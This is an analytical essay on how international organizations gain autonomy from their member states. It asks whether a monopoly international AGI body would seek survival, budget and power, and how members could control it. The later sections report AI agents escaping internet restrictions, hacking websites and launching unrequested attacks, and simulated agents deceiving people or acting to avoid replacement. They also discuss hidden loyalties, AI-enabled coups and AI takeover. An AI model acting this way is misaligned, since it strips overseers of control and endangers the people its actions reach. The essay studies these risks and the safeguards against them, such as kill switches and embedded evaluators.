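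The other source of autonomy is technical complexity. When a task requires years of training, governments find it harder to write their own proposals or to see whom a policy will favor. Organizations whose staff did research to support policymaking scored about 0.7 points higher on practical autonomy, other things being equal. Lall measured freedom in everyday policymaking, not security in office, so José Bustani's dismissal does not contradict this finding.

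Robert Moses's allies in business and the unions protected him while he evicted people, much as charities defended the WFP, which feeds people. An alliance can therefore protect harmful work as well as useful work. Lall's results suggest that alliances have done more good than harm among the organizations he studied, but they won't necessarily do so elsewhere.

### The 2023 book and its reviewer

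Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, extended the data to 54 organizations. He added a third food agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development, and compared four health bodies: the WHO, the UN's AIDS program, the vaccine alliance Gavi, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. He also broadened the definition of technical complexity to cover any task that is hard for states to monitor. Organizations, he wrote, can use "a combination of alliances and stealth to escape subjugation". That is good news when governments are obstructing vaccination and food aid, as in Lall's book, but it would be much less welcome if members had good reasons to restrain the organization.

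A 2024 review of *Making International Institutions Work* describes two other additions to Lall's earlier study. Lall now argues that success and autonomy reinforce each other, because organizations that perform well attract more partners. This is plausible, but it means that the 0.11 in the earlier study cannot all be the effect of autonomy. He also argues that publishing information, evaluating programs, investigating misconduct and consulting the people affected can replace much of the traditional oversight by states. The review notes that these measures may not directly change what officials can do. They make misconduct easier to discover, but someone still needs the power to stop it.

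The reviewer praised the book but objected that Lall's theory gives officials an active part in building alliances, while his empirical analysis pays little attention to them. The theory also does not explain why some secretariats look for outside support and promote their own policies while others are passive. The reviewer's second objection was that organizations with similar autonomy performed very differently, and the reviewer suspected there was more to it than "saying states mess things up while bureaucrats keep things running smoothly".

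### Zombies

An organization can be too weak to do its job and still last for decades. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organizations set up to promote free trade among their members, using yearly data from 1948 to 2013. She counted one as alive in a given year if it held a meeting and its members traded at least as much with each other as economists would predict from their size, distance and shared history. It was a "zombie" if it was active but trade fell short, and dead if it showed no activity. About 52 percent of the cases were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

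The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, stopped holding summits in 1994 because of conflict among its North African members and did not meet in full again until after the Arab Spring.

Gray found that organizations were more likely to be alive if their staff had real authority and worked in an attractive city. She measured attractiveness by the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for hardship posts, because she assumed that good staff avoid such places. The Caribbean trade organization CARICOM, for example, has its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, which was relatively prosperous when members chose it but later became poor and violent. A review commissioned by CARICOM found that the organization had trouble filling senior posts.

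The estimated share of zombies may be too high. Predicted trade is a kind of average, so many groups of countries will trade less than predicted whatever their organization does. A secretariat also cannot make companies export. Some organizations took on other work, too. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade but sent troops into Liberia's civil war in 1990, and many observers regard its peacekeeping as the most effective in Africa. This work saved the organization from irrelevance, though critics could call it mission creep.

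In an August 2026 policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposed judging an organization by comparing its meetings and activities with its own past record. That avoids the problem with trade figures and could help governments tell a temporary lull from real decline. But an organization that has drifted far from its mandate could be very active, so a good score would not show that its members were in control.

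### Which organizations die

More than a third of the intergovernmental organizations created since 1815 no longer exist, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2020).

In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, Debre and Dijkstra (2020) studied which international organizations survive. Of the 150 in their sample, 89 were still operating in 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor and 9 had become part of another organization. The size of the secretariat helped explain the deaths, but wars between members, falling incomes and flexible treaties did not. Their estimates imply that, since 1945, an organization with more than 50 staff has had about a ninth of a smaller one's risk of dying at any given age.

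Only four large organizations in the sample ceased to exist: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission, the Soviet bloc's economic council COMECON, and the little-known Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics. The first three ended only through the upheavals of German rearmament, the Second World War and the end of the Cold War.

The data may overstate how much size protected organizations. Debre and Dijkstra had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the organizations, and most of those without exact numbers had failed. They classed an organization as small when they found no sign of a sizable staff, so some large organizations that died may have been counted as small. Governments also hire more people for organizations they value, and would keep those going whatever their size. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledged this and left open whether size itself helped organizations survive.

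In some cases staff clearly did help. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency campaigned for other governments to pay more and kept operating. Debre and Dijkstra also cite the political economist Susan Strange's explanation that international officials will fight for their organization because they have generous pensions to lose.

A member's departure does not always weaken an organization. Borzyskowski and Vabulas concluded in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some withdrawals hasten an organization's death, but that when a region's dominant power leaves, the remaining members may reform the organization or the departing state may return.

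These findings make "weak or out of control" a slightly misleading choice, because a secretariat can be unable to change its members' policies and still be very hard to close. Governments have to agree to close it and put effort into doing so, though each may lose little by leaving it open.

### Do secretariats expand themselves?

Public choice theorists would expect officials' self-interest to show in staff numbers. In 2007, Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu studied staff growth in international organizations as a possible sign that members had lost control of their agents. In Debre and Dijkstra's data, collected for another purpose, staff numbers rose significantly over the decades, mainly in organizations that were large from the start, and only two organizations in the sample clearly shrank.

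However, secretariats can grow for reasons other than self-interest. If one expands from 200 to 300 people while its membership rises from 50 states to 100, it has three employees per member instead of four. Members may also have given it new tasks. To show self-interest, researchers would have to find growth beyond what membership and workload require, preferably in the organizations that members supervise least. The recent cuts at the UN, the WHO and the refugee agency also show that growth can be reversed when large contributors stop paying.

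Tana Johnson's finding that international officials help to design new bodies with fewer formal controls for states is more telling, because it concerns what officials themselves did. Debre and Dijkstra cite her work to explain why staff might accept their organization being replaced, since they usually help to set up the new one and may keep their jobs. In Debre and Dijkstra's data, organizations with large secretariats were less likely to die but no less likely to be replaced. Intelsat's managers similarly gave up its treaty status and went on running the business.

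But Johnson studied formal rules, and Lall found that these are a poor guide to freedom in practice. Officials may win a founding treaty that grants them wide freedom and then lose that freedom, as the FAO's did. Their involvement isn't necessarily harmful either, since one of Johnson's examples is the WFP, which donors rate among the best international organizations.

### What donor ratings and averages miss

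Lall's ratings draw on more than the opinions of donor officials. Britain and Australia consulted charities, companies and other governments, and the five countries' scores broadly agreed with surveys that included developing countries. But donors decided what to rate. An agency that sent refugees home quickly and cheaply could have scored well on results and cost, even if the refugees had not wanted to go. The same problem arises whenever an organization harms people who have no say in the assessment.

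Averages are also a poor guide to rare disasters. If one organization in a hundred were beyond its members' control, a random sample of 53 would include none about 59 percent of the time. Even if the sample included one, a single bad result would barely change the average relationship between autonomy and performance.

Lall's sample was also not random, because it consisted of organizations that aid donors had a reason to evaluate, most of them working on development, relief or health. It included some with substantial income of their own, such as the World Bank, but none like Intelsat during its early monopoly. His results are good evidence that giving a typical aid agency more freedom would not ruin it, but we can learn very little from them about an organization that already had plenty of money, expertise that its members lacked and no competitor.

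## Would a monopoly AI body seek its own survival, budget and power?

Some proposals for governing AI would create an organization with all of these advantages. In October 2023, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy and colleagues, proposed a secure facility that would be the only one exempt from a global moratorium on training AI models above a set amount of computing power. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals from the same month, would also have the consortium prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally.

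The most detailed plan is William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI". MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, drafted a treaty for it in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), but warned that the specifics were almost certainly wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Their organization would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would need the organization's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ calculations.

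The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes, so all nine founders would just reach the threshold with 67 percent. But companies could buy shares without getting votes. If they bought the 23 percent on offer and those shares weren't counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 percent, and could pass a major decision alone. In MacAskill's summary, two thirds of the founders must also agree, but the draft treaty leaves this out.

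Other proposals take their name from CERN, the European physics laboratory. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found five concepts of a "CERN for AI" and no consistent view of its form or purpose. Such a laboratory need not be a monopoly. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposed that the United States and its allies conduct frontier training runs with companies, while a separate international agency monitored safeguards. MacAskill's organization would both build its own systems and decide whether others could build theirs.

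### What governments and scientists asked for in 2026

Calls for international action in autumn 2026 were for oversight and shared standards, not a joint developer. In September the leaders of Norway and Finland proposed an institution to set standards and help with verification, and Norway's prime minister compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews. On 13 October about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a body to oversee standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks. It would also keep a registry of serious incidents (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026)).

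The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a framework for managing AI risks by 2027, with independent oversight. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes the G20 will sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the compact's four aims as human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit.

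The US government opposes international control of AI. In September President Trump called it a "globalist scheme" (CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026)), and in November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that he would not let anyone stifle the technology. His administration prefers voluntary commitments by companies and agreements with chosen partners. On 15 November it signed a declaration with nine countries on supply chains and sensitive technology, according to Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'*. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China is more open to oversight within a UN framework.

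By 4 December few people knew what form Burnham's compact would take. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, predicted no substantial step when Britain took over the G20 presidency in Miami that month. A monopoly AI body is therefore a remote prospect. MacAskill's reason for drafting a treaty anyway is that some event could suddenly change what governments are willing to do.

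### Survival

MacAskill's treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when AGI had arrived. The draft does not specify who would advise members on the permanent arrangements, but they would probably ask the organization's staff, who would know its systems best.

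The staff's answer would affect their own future. If AGI arrived in 2030, the deadline would be 2035. Each year's delay in recognizing it would give the interim organization another year, up to 2045. OpenAI and Microsoft faced a similar problem because some of Microsoft's rights under their contract depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

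The draft also does not specify what happens if members miss the deadline. If the organization continued by default, disagreement among members would be enough to keep it going, and its staff would not have to persuade anyone to extend its life. Its finances could also help it survive. Robert Moses kept his authority alive by issuing new bonds before the old ones ran out. MacAskill's organization would sell shares in stages to pay for successive training runs, and each sale would add investors who might lose money if it closed.

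Whether the staff of a monopoly AI body would want it to last depends partly on what would replace it. AI specialists can usually find well-paid work elsewhere, unlike many UN officials with pensions to protect. The staff might gain from closure if members planned to let private companies resume frontier development, but would lose their line of work if members planned to end it altogether. Intelsat's managers accepted the end of its treaty status when they could keep running the business. Staff recommending closure with no successor organization to join would be stronger evidence against a survival motive.

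### Budget

MacAskill's proposal already contains a first argument for a larger budget. He wants bigger training runs so that the project will be far enough ahead of its competitors to slow down at dangerous moments. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so one ten times larger could cost $10 trillion.

Staff could make an honest case for each further increase. A larger model might speed up medical research or help to find flaws in existing systems. Members would find these claims hard to refute because the model would not exist yet. The World Bank's appraisals had the same weakness. Members of an AI organization would also share its profits, which could give them a financial reason to accept optimistic forecasts, just as the European Patent Office's members have a financial reason to favor more patents.

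Officials can behave this way without being greedy. A safety team could reason that it needed a larger model to study the risks of its current one, and then an even larger one, much as police training grew into legal reform.

The safety argument should weaken as the monopoly becomes more secure, since an organization with no competitors does not need to stay ahead of them. A request for smaller training runs at that point would count against a budget motive. If the organization kept asking for larger ones, members should ask what had replaced the original reason. They would have to look at computing power as well as staff numbers, because an organization that used AI for much of its work could employ fewer people while becoming far more expensive.

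### Power

A monopoly AI body would produce most of the evidence about whether its own systems were safe, so outsiders would have trouble checking its claims. The IMF's small borrowers have the same trouble when they cannot test the forecast behind a loan condition. An official might be able to change a vote, and so gain influence, by choosing which tests to run or how much uncertainty to report, without falsifying any results.

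Under MacAskill's draft, the organization could also change the computing limit above which members need its permission. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a company could use an eighth as many calculations to match a model that once took 10²⁷. To keep control of models with that capability, the organization would have to lower the limit to an eighth of its original level, and more companies would then need its approval. This might be a sensible safety measure, but it would also enlarge the organization's authority. Intelsat had a similar conflict of interest when it judged how much would-be rivals would harm it.

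The IAEA's negative finding on Iraq is evidence against this kind of self-interest, because a finding of danger might have made its inspectors' work seem more important. Officials whose influence depends on being believed have a reason to be accurate, and that reason is stronger when others can check their findings.

Few governments could now check a frontier AI developer. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the US government's AI standards center at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Separating the developer from the inspectors, as Belfield proposes, would help, provided the inspectors did not depend on the developer for their tests or their careers. A record of staff publishing results that delayed their own organization's systems would be good evidence that the organization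 was not seeking power.

### What frontier developers have done

Frontier AI companies provide the closest existing evidence, because they hold similar technology and some began with public-spirited aims. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money for computing power and staff. The company limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation, which has both commercial and social aims, and removed the limits on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors.

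This change illustrates the budget motive. OpenAI's leaders could argue at each stage that they needed more capital to pursue the original mission, and they may have been right. The new structure also gave investors a larger stake in the company's growth. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated safeguards before the 2025 change went ahead, so OpenAI was not completely free to rewrite its own terms.

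OpenAI's board had tried to use its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

OpenAI's employees had money at stake in a planned share sale when they backed Sam Altman against the board, but many may also have trusted him or thought the board had explained itself badly. The episode shows that a board may be unable to remove an executive if the staff refuse to work without him, though it does not show that Altman wanted to put growth ahead of safety. José Bustani could not reverse his dismissal from the OPCW because he had no comparable group behind him.

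In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safety measures did not keep up with its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Staff at an international organization might likewise reinterpret a safety rule once it became burdensome, especially if they had written it themselves.

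### Would a monopoly behave better?

One could reply that competition drove these changes. OpenAI needed capital partly because others were spending heavily, and Anthropic's new policy explicitly mentions competitors. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that trying to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety. A monopoly could test a model for another six months without a rival overtaking it.

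The reply is strongest for Anthropic's pledge. It is weaker for OpenAI, which would have needed expensive chips even without a rival. Competition mattered differently in November 2023, when Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's employees. Employees of a monopoly would have fewer such offers, but a strike could do more damage if their employer ran the only frontier systems.

MacAskill's organization might also face competition. He acknowledges that it would be less likely than a UN-led project to include China, and that China's absence could lead to a race. The organization's staff could then point to a foreign rival when asking for more money, and members would have to rely partly on those staff to judge how close the rival was.

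Competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practices attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies often then take an interest in the same practices. Amodei has an interest in saying this, and Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. But if Amodei is even partly right, a monopoly would remove one source of pressure to be safe as well as the pressure to hurry.

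### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 developers sometimes accepted delays despite competition. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training, the company said it would pause training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate other software. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this hurt the company's competitive position. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

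In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he also proposed a 60-to-90-day waiting period before any company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

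These decisions are easier to explain if developers care about safety as well as growth, or if they expect an accident to harm them more than a delay would. OpenAI's September pause followed a series of security failures that had already brought it political and public scrutiny, so the company may have had a commercial reason to be cautious.

Outsiders also struggle to verify a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, objects that Anthropic alone knows when it originally planned to start training and will decide when it is ready. It concedes that the schedule probably did change, because Anthropic mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. An international organization usually has immunity from lawsuits and issues no prospectus, so its members would have to write equivalent checks into its treaty.

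A monopoly AI body would probably have less reason to rush than today's developers. Its motives to survive and keep control of its field could be just as strong, because neither depends on having a competitor. The evidence suggests that good initial intentions and a safety policy the body can rewrite itself would be weak protection against these motives, though it does not show that staff would always act on them.

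### AI agents as another link in the chain

The staff of a monopoly AI body would often delegate work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers with limited supervision. This would add a step to the usual chain of delegation, because the staff would act for the members and also have to supervise agents of their own.

AI systems have already exceeded their instructions. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* mentions OpenAI agents that hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and similar reports from other developers. The effects resemble slippage, but an AI system does not need ambitions to produce them. It may use prohibited means to complete a task because its training rewarded completion more reliably than obedience.

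The same process could produce behavior that looks like seeking a larger budget. Suppose staff used an AI system to draft proposals for new training runs, and trained it on which drafts the board approved. If the board tended to approve optimistic proposals, the system could learn to write optimistic ones. The World Bank's staff developed a similar habit through their careers, but the AI system could develop it without having a career to protect.

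Survival could become a concern at this level too. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes experiments in which some AI agents took deceptive or harmful actions when they faced conflicting goals or possible replacement. These were simulations, and they do not show that systems in everyday use routinely behave this way. But they mean that even if the body's human staff supported a shutdown, members could not rule out that its AI systems would resist.

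Some of the controls that members use on officials, such as refusing a second term or threatening a budget, would not work on an AI system, which has no salary or reputation to lose. Staff could instead test the system repeatedly, restrict its access or go back to an earlier version, which they cannot do with a colleague. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in November that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

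Members deciding on the organization's next charter or training run would therefore need to know which parts of the staff's advice came from the organization's own AI systems, and whether anyone outside had checked those parts.

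## Would holding the only frontier AI free its leaders from member states?

An organization may want independence but lack the means to get it. All eight organizations depended on something that governments could refuse, such as money, land, votes or market access. A body that held the only frontier AI systems might be able to replace more of these than Intelsat or the European Patent Office could.

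### From written instructions to world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes the most extreme form of this possibility, arguing that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a de facto world government. William MacAskill's plan for Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

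Developers train a model to follow a written specification of how it should behave, and somebody has to write that specification and settle the cases it leaves unclear. Forethought expects the project's governing board to keep this authority. If the training works, that would give the board control of the AGI and any later systems.

The next step is a rapid gain in capability. AGI could do AI research, and the better systems it produced could do that research faster still. If this "intelligence explosion" went far enough, the project would soon have superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human. The project would gain most if the improvement was fast, lasted a long time and needed no outside help.

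The project would then have an advantage that no state could check. Forethought suggests the project could automate 99 percent of the economy, raise its own army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It might hand power back, but nobody could force it to. Forethought calls these examples speculative and also considers futures in which progress slows and competitors catch up.

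Each step could fail. AI systems do not yet follow their instructions reliably, as was clear when OpenAI's agents hacked into websites. If a monopoly AI body had the same problem with far more capable systems, its leaders, like everyone else, would lose control of them.

Even if the training worked, under this argument the governing board would be in charge, and in an international organization the board represents the member states. The executive head and staff would escape the members' control only if they could train the systems to follow different instructions without the board noticing. That is plausible because the staff do the training, but it is a further assumption. Forethought's argument is mainly about whether the rest of the world could check the project, not whether members could check the people who run it.

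The gain in capability could be slow, because AI researchers, human or not, need scarce chips to run their experiments. The speed of research also determines how much a lead matters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That is a modest lead at the present pace, but if AI made the leader's research ten times faster, the leader could make almost six years of progress at today's pace in those seven months. A monopoly would have an even longer lead, provided its members had really stopped their own work and no outsider was close behind.

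Superintelligence would also need time to build robots, weapons and power plants, and governments could act before it finished. Forethought notes that other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts for making chips, to get access to the leading model. It expects such threats to work less well against a coalition, which would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. But those armies and factories would belong to the members, so the project's leaders would depend on member governments for protection from outsiders.

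Forethought does not estimate how likely all this is. If each of the three steps had an even chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, the chance of a de facto world government would be one in eight. If there were then an even chance that the staff could also deceive the board, the chance of leaders escaping member states' control would be one in sixteen. These numbers are only illustrative, but even a much lower probability would matter for an outcome this serious.

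### Rich, but not rich enough

A body that sold access to the only frontier AI would have an enormous income by the standards of international organizations. The comparison below uses the UN's regular budget, which excludes peacekeeping.

| 2026 | $ billion | Multiple of the UN regular budget |
|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | 3.45 | 1 |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of July | More than 65 | 19 |
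| OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, September | About 70 | 20 |
| Planned capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | About 725 | 210 |

Reuters reported the Anthropic figure from one source, and Axios reported the OpenAI figure from unnamed sources, so both are uncertain. Both figures are recent sales projected over a full year, and they don't measure profit. The capital spending figure is a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware, and it covers more than AI, although data centers account for much of it.

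A monopoly AI body with the combined revenue of both companies would take in $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four technology companies plan to spend. Even with no other costs, it would need more than seven years to save the $1 trillion that MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost. It could charge higher prices than competing companies can, but it would probably still have to ask governments or investors for capital. Members could attach conditions each time, as the World Bank's members could when it needed a capital increase.

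That gives members little control over a body that is content with its existing systems. Customers' payments might cover the running costs for years. The head of a monopoly AI body might become more independent by building less, unlike Robert Moses, who had to keep building to keep his authority alive.

Members could still restrict the organization's sales. MacAskill's plan for Forethought lists a ban on AI products among the threats other democracies could use to persuade the United States to share control. Members could threaten the organization with the same ban, although their own hospitals and companies would then lose the service.

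### Who could check its reports?

Members who had closed their own frontier projects would have no comparable systems to test the body's claims against. But outsiders can learn a lot about a model without being able to build one. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the company's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 percent.

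In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could question staff and watch training as it happens, while an institute that receives a finished model mainly sees how it behaves. The evaluators could therefore notice if staff left out an unfavorable test, the kind of omission a governing board would find hardest to detect.

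These arrangements depend on the companies' cooperation, but the members of an international organization could require access in its treaty. Replacing evaluators' tools would be harder. An evaluator can now use one company's AI to examine another's. Under a monopoly, evaluators would have to rely on older systems or on the organization's own AI, which might share the faults the evaluators were looking for.

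*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to get bad news to the people in charge. The paper concerns a project run by the US government, but many of its proposals would also suit an international one. Staff would report test results at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. A board of technical experts would have the legal power to block the training of a new model. A separate team would estimate the risks, so that the people responsible for reducing them would not be assessing their own work.

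For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other senior officials. Critical intelligence had taken nine and a half hours to reach the White House, and CRITIC cut that to less than an hour in its first year. By 1979 it delivered each message to all its recipients at once.

If the Security Council had been on such a list in January 1994, UN officials could not have kept the warning from Rwanda to themselves. But only the National Security Agency could transmit a CRITIC message, so whoever ran an international version might still be able to withhold a message. Member states would be safer if they ran the international version themselves.

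### When leaders no longer need their staff

A leader who wants to defy the members needs people to help, and some may refuse, resign or warn a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint by doing work that now requires many willing people. Leaders could also train AI systems to be loyal to them personally, and might be able to hide that loyalty.

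Suppose an organization employs 1,000 researchers and needs 600 of them to train its next model. The project stops if more than 400 refuse to work. If AI does a quarter of the work, 450 people are enough, so more than 550 would have to refuse to stop the project. If AI does 90 percent of the work, 60 people are enough, and the leaders could continue even if 940 refused. This assumes that any researcher can do any job, but a few specialists might be impossible to replace.

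AI companies have not reached that point. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, though, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

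In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. An organization that dismissed its human researchers at this stage would probably do much worse research. Its leaders might accept that if they wanted to keep control of existing systems rather than improve them.

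Replacing staff who can refuse orders with AI would not always favor the leaders. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees brought back a chief executive the board had dismissed by threatening to leave. If AI did most of the work, a board could replace an executive without fearing a staff walkout. Who benefits from automation therefore depends on who can change the systems' instructions and access codes. If only the executive head can, member states lose the help of staff who might refuse the head's orders and gain nothing in return.

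Hastings-Woodhouse would let technical staff trigger an emergency pause, and would give anyone who objected to a decision a representative to argue their case without naming them. The board would also limit what AI systems could do without human approval. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, likewise recommend that governments keep meaningful human oversight as they automate officials' decisions. They warn that AGI could otherwise give a state unprecedented means of surveillance and control. However, requiring human approval does little if the head can quickly replace anyone who withholds it. People authorized to stop the systems would need protection from dismissal, as the European Patent Office's appeal judges have.

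### Land, electricity and chips

For now, governments have more direct means of control than staffing or budgets. Data centers need electricity and stand on a country's territory, where its police or army can enter them. If an executive head openly defied a united membership, governments could cut off the organization's electricity within minutes.

Chip suppliers also have influence, but it works more slowly. If a country stopped selling chips, or the machines that make them, it would hold back the organization's next systems, but the existing ones would keep running. Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips, is not among the founders in MacAskill's plan.

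Some members have more of these tools than others. The United States could cut off the data centers on its soil, but New Zealand could do so only if it hosted some. A member that preferred to leave would have to build its own data center and would need a competitive model to run in it. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center took about four months.

With present technology, leaders could resist the members only if the members disagreed among themselves or did not dare to interrupt a service they relied on. This would change if AI systems could defend data centers or copy themselves to places the members did not know about. Members would need to put their safeguards in place before then.

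### The atomic authority of 1946

The United States proposed a similar monopoly in 1946. That January, the government asked a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to plan the control of nuclear energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which appeared in March, argued that letting nations run their own plants under international inspection offered no promise of security. It proposed instead an Atomic Development Authority that would control the raw materials, run all the dangerous plants and have the only right to do research on nuclear explosives. Nations could run safer activities under license.

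Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the UN in June. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), said the Authority should have "the great power inherent in possession of leadership in knowledge". He wanted it to be better informed than any government so that it could detect cheating and decide which activities were dangerous. The founders would therefore have deliberately given the Authority the advantage in knowledge that IMF staff have over small borrowers, and let it help decide how far its own monopoly extended.

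Acheson and Lilienthal's committee worried most that a country would seize the plants on its territory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* conceded that the Authority could not defend a plant against its host country, and that a UN guard would be little more than a token. It proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations so that a country that seized its share would gain no lasting advantage. The seizure would warn everyone else, and the country would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. Baruch thought it might take 12 months to make one bomb, or less with secret preparation.

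With AI, that time would be shorter, because a country that seized a data center containing a finished model could start using the model the same day. Spreading data centers among members would help, but members would also need a way to stop a seized model from running.

The plan failed mainly over a different kind of control. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to protect a country that broke the agreement. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that many delegates privately called this unrealistic. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed instead that states ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, as the American ambassador in Moscow reported to Washington (Smith (1946)). That proposal would have required the United States to give up its bombs, whereas Baruch's plan let it keep them until controls were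 working.

Gromyko also objected to the Authority itself. According to the press report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he told the Security Council that a majority in the control body might make one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet Union could not count on its goodwill. He did not want such a body interfering in a country's economy. He feared that other members would capture the Authority, a reasonable fear when most UN members were closer to Washington than to Moscow.

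Better voting rules might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an archive of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but doubted that an agreement was possible or even desirable. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Soviet Union was secretly developing its own bomb at the time, using information from its spies.

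The American planners paid less attention to whether the Authority's own officials would obey. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggested that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, could supervise them much as congressional committees supervise American agencies, and left the details for later. If the Council's usual veto had applied, any permanent member could have protected an official whom the others wanted to overrule.

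### Kill switches, split weights and votes

MacAskill's plan, written for Forethought, also spreads facilities among members, putting half of the proposed organization's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. It adds two safeguards that nuclear plants could not have had.

Under the plan, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches that shut the data centers down. The organization would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Each founder would hold a part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders (six out of nine) agreed.

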